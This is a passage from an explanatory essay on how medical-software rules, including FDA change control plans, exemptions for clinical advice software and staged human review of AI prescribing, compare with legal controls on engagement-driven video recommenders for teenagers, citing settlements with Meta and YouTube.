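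The largest sum would go to schools, which want companies to cover costs such as counselling. YouTube has agreed in principle to pay thousands of districts around $3 billion and add safeguards for teenagers, according to The Straits Times' *YouTube finalising multibillion-dollar settlement with US schools over social media addiction claims*. A majority of the districts must still sign the deal, and thousands of individual claims against YouTube would continue regardless.

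Lawsuits can also change products. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay nearly every US state and territory up to $18 billion in total. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists daily time limits that teenagers can't turn off, default blocks at night and silent notifications during school hours. Much like a dose ceiling, these are hard limits on actions that apply whatever the recommender has learned. Meta called on YouTube to adopt them too, since teenagers restricted on one app move to another. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, rejected joining and said the platform already had safeguards, according to Daily Sabah's *YouTube CEO rejects joining Meta child safety settlement* (2026).

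Damages give companies a reason to look for harm, but they come years after the harm occurs. Confidential settlements also keep the most useful evidence, such as internal tests on heavy users, from the public.

### Medical software that changes after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can act earlier, because the maker of software that counts as a medical device generally needs the agency's permission to sell it and to make any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Applied strictly, this rule would make online learning impossible, because every update might need a new application.

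In 2022 Congress provided a way round this problem with the *predetermined change control plan*. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the risks of each. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without seeking permission again. A plan for an opioid program might allow monthly retraining, provided that each new version passed a test for severe pain and breathing trouble on records not used to train it. Raising the ceiling from 12 tablets to 20 would need a new application. Learning in batches fits this scheme better than revising the program after every patient, because nobody could test each version if it changed that often.

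Some software that advises doctors escapes device regulation altogether. Under a law of 2016, it must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns from monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not directly to a patient.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and needn't rely primarily on the software.

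Beth Israel's tool might qualify if it showed doctors the facts behind each predicted number of tablets. A program that set morphine doses hour by hour from patients' vital signs probably wouldn't. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach somewhat, saying it wouldn't enforce device rules against some software that offers a single recommendation when only one option makes clinical sense.

The fourth condition is a weak defence against a bad reward. A doctor using Practice Fusion's alert could see that it responded to pain scores, but not that an opioid maker had paid for it. Prosecutors pursued that deal largely under kickback law, and in January 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that Practice Fusion would pay $145 million. An RL program may be even harder to review, because a doctor who can read the patient's age and pain score still can't tell from them why the program scores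 nine tablets higher than eight.

### Staged human review

A regulator could also let software prescribe on its own and reduce human supervision in stages. For example, a state could allow an AI to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

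The short list would limit the damage from any single mistake, and the stages would put the closest supervision where the company knows least. But with so few patients, only fairly common problems would show up. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6%, which may be acceptable for a skin cream.

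For opioids, the same stages would end too early. A hospital that discharged 100 surgical patients a week would reach the 500th in five weeks, but persistent use can't show up until about three months after surgery. Doctors would have moved to weekly samples before the first results on persistent use came in. Counting only patients with completed follow-up would fix this, though the hospital would have to pay for months of close review. Opioids would also raise a legal problem, because federal rules require a registered practitioner to issue prescriptions for controlled drugs.

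### Should feeds face medical rules?

The two legal regimes put the burden of proof in different places:

| | Regulated medical software in the US | Video feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | The maker generally needs FDA permission | No approval needed in the US or EU |
| Later changes | Within an approved plan, or with new permission if significant | Free to change, though the largest platforms in the EU must assess major risks |
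| Who has to produce evidence | The maker | In the EU, platforms and their auditors. In US lawsuits, the people harmed |
| Important gap | Some software that advises doctors is exempt | Few rules refer to the reward or the horizon |

There are good reasons not to apply every medical rule to video recommendation, though it seems odd that a program that chooses acne creams should face more scrutiny than one that chooses videos for a lonely 14-year-old.

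In the United States, the most serious objection to regulating recommenders is freedom of speech. A regulator that approves feeds in advance would have some power over what people see, and governments might use that power against their critics. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to carry and promote as protected expression. It did not decide whether the same protection covers an algorithm that responds only to how users behave, a description that largely fits an engagement-driven RL recommender. The courts may therefore allow rules on a recommender's time horizon and rewards, even where they wouldn't allow similar rules on content.

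Medicine also has clearer outcomes. A regulator can check whether a drug reduces pain and how many patients stop breathing after taking it. There is no agreed measure of whether a video feed benefits its users, and a company required to prove a benefit would choose the survey most favourable to it. Requiring approval for each of the thousands of experiments a large platform runs every year would also be unreasonable, because it would delay improvements along with harms, and the largest companies could afford the paperwork more easily than their rivals.

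Medical regulation is less demanding than its reputation suggests. The FDA lets many devices onto the market because they resemble older ones, often without a new clinical trial. It also approved OxyContin in 1995, and the drug was later widely misused.

A narrower rule borrowed from medicine would avoid most of these objections. A platform could declare in advance how far its engineers may alter the reward and horizon of feeds for minors. Retraining within those limits would need no permission. Changes beyond them, such as a longer horizon or a new reward for late-night viewing, would first need a trial with a holdout group and a rule for when to stop it. The regulator would not have to judge individual videos, but it would need staff who could tell when a company had described its reward dishonestly.
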